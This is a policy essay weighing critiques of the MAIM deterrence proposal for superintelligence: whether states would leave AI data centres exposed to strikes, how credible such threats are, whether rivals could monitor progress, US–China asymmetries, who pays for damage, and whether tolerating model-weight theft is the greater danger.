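Governments have a choice about a lab's exposure to attack only if they can change it, by burying the site or spreading its work over many places. Exposure could also shrink without any construction. One of Delaney's readers suggests that AI agents might eventually do all of a lab's coding, check the whole codebase for flaws and replace the employees whom spies recruit. Hackers and insiders could then do little, though the building would be as easy to bomb as before.

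### Would a government leave its best industry undefended?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique of MAIM, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr and Mueller have since proposed policies that would make AI harder to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, defend it actively, and build in spare capacity. He also suggests that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. They present this as a way to avoid disaster, whoever is ahead.

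Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace, he says, depended on each side's certainty that it could retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja had already said that their case does not rest on the nuclear comparison. They argue against hardening on the grounds that it uses up resources a state could have spent on research and reveals the state's intentions. If a state hardens its project after repeated warnings, they say, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" that it is belligerent. That inference is weaker now that owners may build stronger roofs simply to protect against drones.

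The Cold War shows that governments can accept exposure. Under the ABM Treaty, both superpowers left most of their cities open to nuclear attack, and cities are worth far more than data centres. But each also kept missiles that could survive a first strike. An exposed data centre gives its owner no way to retaliate, so the owner would have to rely on nuclear forces that a rival's superintelligence might one day disable.

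Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree most about how AI will advance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, so that no country ever gains the power to disarm another overnight. If he is right, a hardened data centre should not frighten anyone into a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI systems that do research without human help could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, which could make a hardened site extremely dangerous. Mazarr concedes that his view could change if a single profound threshold appeared. Whether hardening calms or alarms a rival therefore depends largely on how AI will advance, and neither side can prove its forecast.

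Another difficulty is that Mazarr's plan calls for the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own infrastructure. If China also hid parts of its infrastructure, the United States would find it harder to learn about Chinese AI.

Some of the pressure to protect AI in 2026 is compatible with leaving labs open to strikes. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the President to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The attacks it describes are poisoned training data, copying a model through its answers, and tampering with suppliers, and a lab could defend against all of these without hardening its buildings. The UAE, by contrast, is considering putting data centres underground because Iranian drones have already hit data centres there. The objection that no government will accept exposure is therefore strongest for countries under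 attack, and weaker for the United States and China, whose largest sites are mostly out of drone range.

### Who would believe the threat?

Mazarr says MAIM's basic threat "just isn't credible". He says neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

A rival that only wanted to interrupt one training run could attack a single campus. The threat of such a limited strike is more believable than that of a wider attack, but the strike would achieve less because the targeted country could carry on at its other campuses.

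Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could deter even a limited attack. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would presumably be even riskier for the attacker. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

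Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American policy as evidence that vague threats can deter. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without saying exactly what would trigger it, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. But if a vague nuclear threat can protect a power grid, it may also be able to protect a data centre by deterring the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

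The commenter who speaks for the MAIM paper calls such a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", and considers it plausible but destabilising. A president could make the threat in a speech, without any digging that satellites could detect, so a ban on bunkers would not prevent it. But rivals might doubt the threat, because a government that started a nuclear war over a data centre would be risking its own cities for a building it could replace.

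Attitudes could also change. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that officials who grasp the stakes may come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war. There is little sign of this so far. Mazarr says most reports suggest Chinese officials see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about military AI.

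Even a believable threat might not stop a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND critique as saying that a state loses essentially as much by halting a project as by having it destroyed in an attack, so it might as well carry on. The losses aren't quite equal, because a state that halts keeps its chips and can use them for ordinary work. Suppose a strike would destroy a $36 billion site and the project has a 5 percent chance of finishing before the strike. If the state risks nothing else, carrying on is the better bet whenever success is worth more than $684 billion, or 19 times the value of the site. A government that expected to dominate the world would surely value success more highly than that.

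MIRI makes a similar point about how much there is to gain, but adds that cautious leaders might still hold back if they thought failure was very likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of strikes is useful even against a state that keeps racing, because it would push that state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection.

Doubts about whether the threat is credible count against MAIM as deterrence, but they don't show that a state would be safer if it hardened its own sites. In the example above, the rival can still stop the project 95 percent of the time if the site is exposed, but only by carrying out the attack that the threat was supposed to make unnecessary.

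### Could a rival see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals will both overestimate and underestimate each other's progress. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares an attack, although China only wants to offer cloud computing across the country. In another, American spies miss a new kind of model and China gets superintelligence first.

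Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips and data centres. Better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much, and satellites can't photograph them. He cites R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. Its release surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

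The problem is worse if AI progress is fast. Suppose a government needs two months to notice that a rival has automated its research and another month to prepare an attack. It could interrupt a six-month sprint to superintelligence halfway through, but a three-week sprint would be over before it could act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the sprint at months to years. Arnold fears that even a small chance of a much faster one could start a spiral in which each side considers attacking because it expects the other to attack first. Mazarr quotes the RAND critique's warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

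Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They also say a government need not announce a precise red line, meaning an act that would trigger an attack. A state can be vague at first, explain itself in continuing talks, and use mild sabotage as a warning if the talks fail.

Governments would spy on each other and panic even without MAIM. But a government that wrongly believes its rival is about to win can act on that mistake more easily if the rival's data centre is unhardened. Hardening would reduce this risk, though it could also cause the panic.

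MIRI instead proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily than automated research, though the world would get some of AI's benefits later. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better inspections could support earlier red lines. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing, and that government and industry build a data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify.

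Enforcing earlier red lines would also depend on data centres being vulnerable to attack. The essay on MIRI's site begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international halt to frontier AI, in which countries would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a halt can be enforced this way only if airstrikes can destroy data centres. The observability objection is therefore mostly about when to attack, and better monitoring would address more of it than hardening data centres would.

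### Will large sites keep their importance?

Leaving buildings open to strikes is of little use if a state can do without them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers may learn to train one model across many sites, and that research on algorithms does not depend on any particular building.

A reader of Delaney's essay calculates that if training becomes about three times as efficient each year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. A government could hide a $4 million project in almost any office block.

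Methods that need less computing power also help the owners of big data centres. A state with a huge cluster could reach any dangerous level of AI years before anyone could reach it in an office block, so rivals worried about the first state to get there would still want to be able to attack the large sites. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that MAIM could hold for "some years" until governments have something easier to verify.

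Unlike doubts about threats or red lines, this objection counts against leaving labs exposed, because it implies that the policy will be useful only for a limited time. A modest agreement reached soon could cover the period when large sites matter most, whereas a treaty that took a decade to negotiate might keep buildings vulnerable after they had stopped mattering much.

### Is China as exposed as the United States?

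MAIM assumes that both superpowers can disable each other's projects. Delaney points out a difficulty for China, which seemingly cannot use the missiles that can reach the American mainland, the DF-5B and DF-41, for a strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. American officers would see the missiles coming and might have to decide how to respond before they knew what the missiles carried.

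The United States can launch conventional missiles and aircraft from bases and carriers in the western Pacific. China has nothing comparable near the American mainland. An American strike on a Chinese data centre could still start a nuclear war, but the Chinese government would have less reason to mistake the first missile for a nuclear one.

Spying is unequal in the opposite direction. Arnold judges that American labs are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones. At least a dozen labs in the United States are developing frontier models, and even the largest have been careless about security. Chinese firms have close ties to a government that faces few legal limits on watching its own citizens. Outsiders can study the many models that Chinese companies publish, but not the ones they keep private.

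China can more easily look inside American labs and interfere with them, while the United States is better able to bomb Chinese ones. These advantages may roughly balance while American security stays lax, but they would no longer do so if American labs adopted SL5. China would lose much of its inside access and might be left mainly with missiles it would hardly dare to launch, even though the American campuses would look exposed in satellite images.

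China would keep some options. Delaney lists covertly hiring saboteurs to damage a site's grid connections, which does not require access to the lab. He thinks each more violent step is much less likely than the one before it. The most violent on his list is setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics across the continental United States.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss these differences, which matter a great deal for a rule that lets labs guard against theft but not harden themselves against strikes. The same limits on buildings would not leave American and Chinese labs equally exposed. American negotiators who wanted China to accept such a rule might have to offer more inspections than they received. China might have to open labs that foreign spies now find hard to enter.

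### Who pays for the damage?

Governments would decide whether to leave AI sites exposed, but in the United States companies own the buildings. Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker for simplicity and acknowledges that this describes China better than the United States.

A company has no interest in leaving its site open to attack to keep the peace. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage. If a $36 billion site had a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed, the expected loss would be $360 million a year. If a government forbade the company to protect the site, the company could reasonably ask it to pay that amount.

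A superpower could afford that. It might be harder to compensate the company's customers, who could lose data as Amazon's did in the Gulf, or to compensate the lab for months of lost work. These expenses don't make it impossible to leave labs exposed, but Hendrycks and Khoja's essay does not mention them.

Countries that host foreign data centres have a stronger complaint. A Gulf state might suffer a strike because an American company was training a model on its land, even though the state had no say in the decision. It would gain little from a bargain between Washington and Beijing to leave the site open to attack. A rule could allow defences against drones and small missile attacks. Host countries would probably insist on at least those, and some might refuse to sign a rule that allowed less. The United States and China could avoid much of this problem by keeping their most advanced training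 runs at home.

### Is tolerating theft the greater danger?

Critics who want labs tightly secured think MAIM puts too much emphasis on keeping sites open to attack and too little on what a superpower would do with a stolen model.

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a companion post to the MAIM paper, calls SL5 "a remarkably daunting task" and arguably much less crucial than security against terrorists and insiders. It proposes aiming for SL3 or SL4. Those levels differ greatly, since only SL4 is meant to stop the routine operations of the best state hackers. A lab at SL4 would be vulnerable only to the few thefts that a top state prioritizes. But a top state is most likely to prioritize stealing the model that most needs protection, one about to automate AI research.

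Delaney says that someone who favoured MAIM could advise labs not to pursue SL5 at all, so that rivals can see what they are doing and cyberattacks remain effective. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing weights is "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

Calling theft a form of sabotage overlooks one of MAIM's two aims, which is to stop a rival from losing control of its AI. Theft makes that danger worse, because the original project continues and the thief can start another. If each country had a 10 percent chance of losing control of its system, and the chances were independent, there would be a 19 percent chance that at least one would lose control. The risks may not be independent, because both systems would share the same flaws, but the thief would also know less about how to handle those flaws.

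Stealing a model could provoke the race that MAIM is supposed to prevent. A thief with enough chips could use the model to start the automated research that Hendrycks treats as a red line. Both governments would then be close to that line, and each would have good reason to fear the other.

The thief might also guard the model so badly that it leaks to the public, an outcome Hendrycks and colleagues fear more than theft by a superpower.

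Defenders of MAIM have two good replies. First, RAND's experts could not agree in 2024 that anyone can reliably stop a top state's best operations, so a plan that depends on stopping them might fail just when it matters. Second, a rival that loses all hope of catching up may become more willing to fight, though only if it was already close to fighting.

Neither reply justifies leaving the weights easy to steal. The first is a reason a lab may not prevent every theft, and the second is a reason to reassure a worried rival in some other way. Hendrycks and colleagues could stop tolerating theft and still oppose bunkers. MAIM would then lose some of the spying and covert sabotage that make it less violent, and the loss would hurt China more than the United States.
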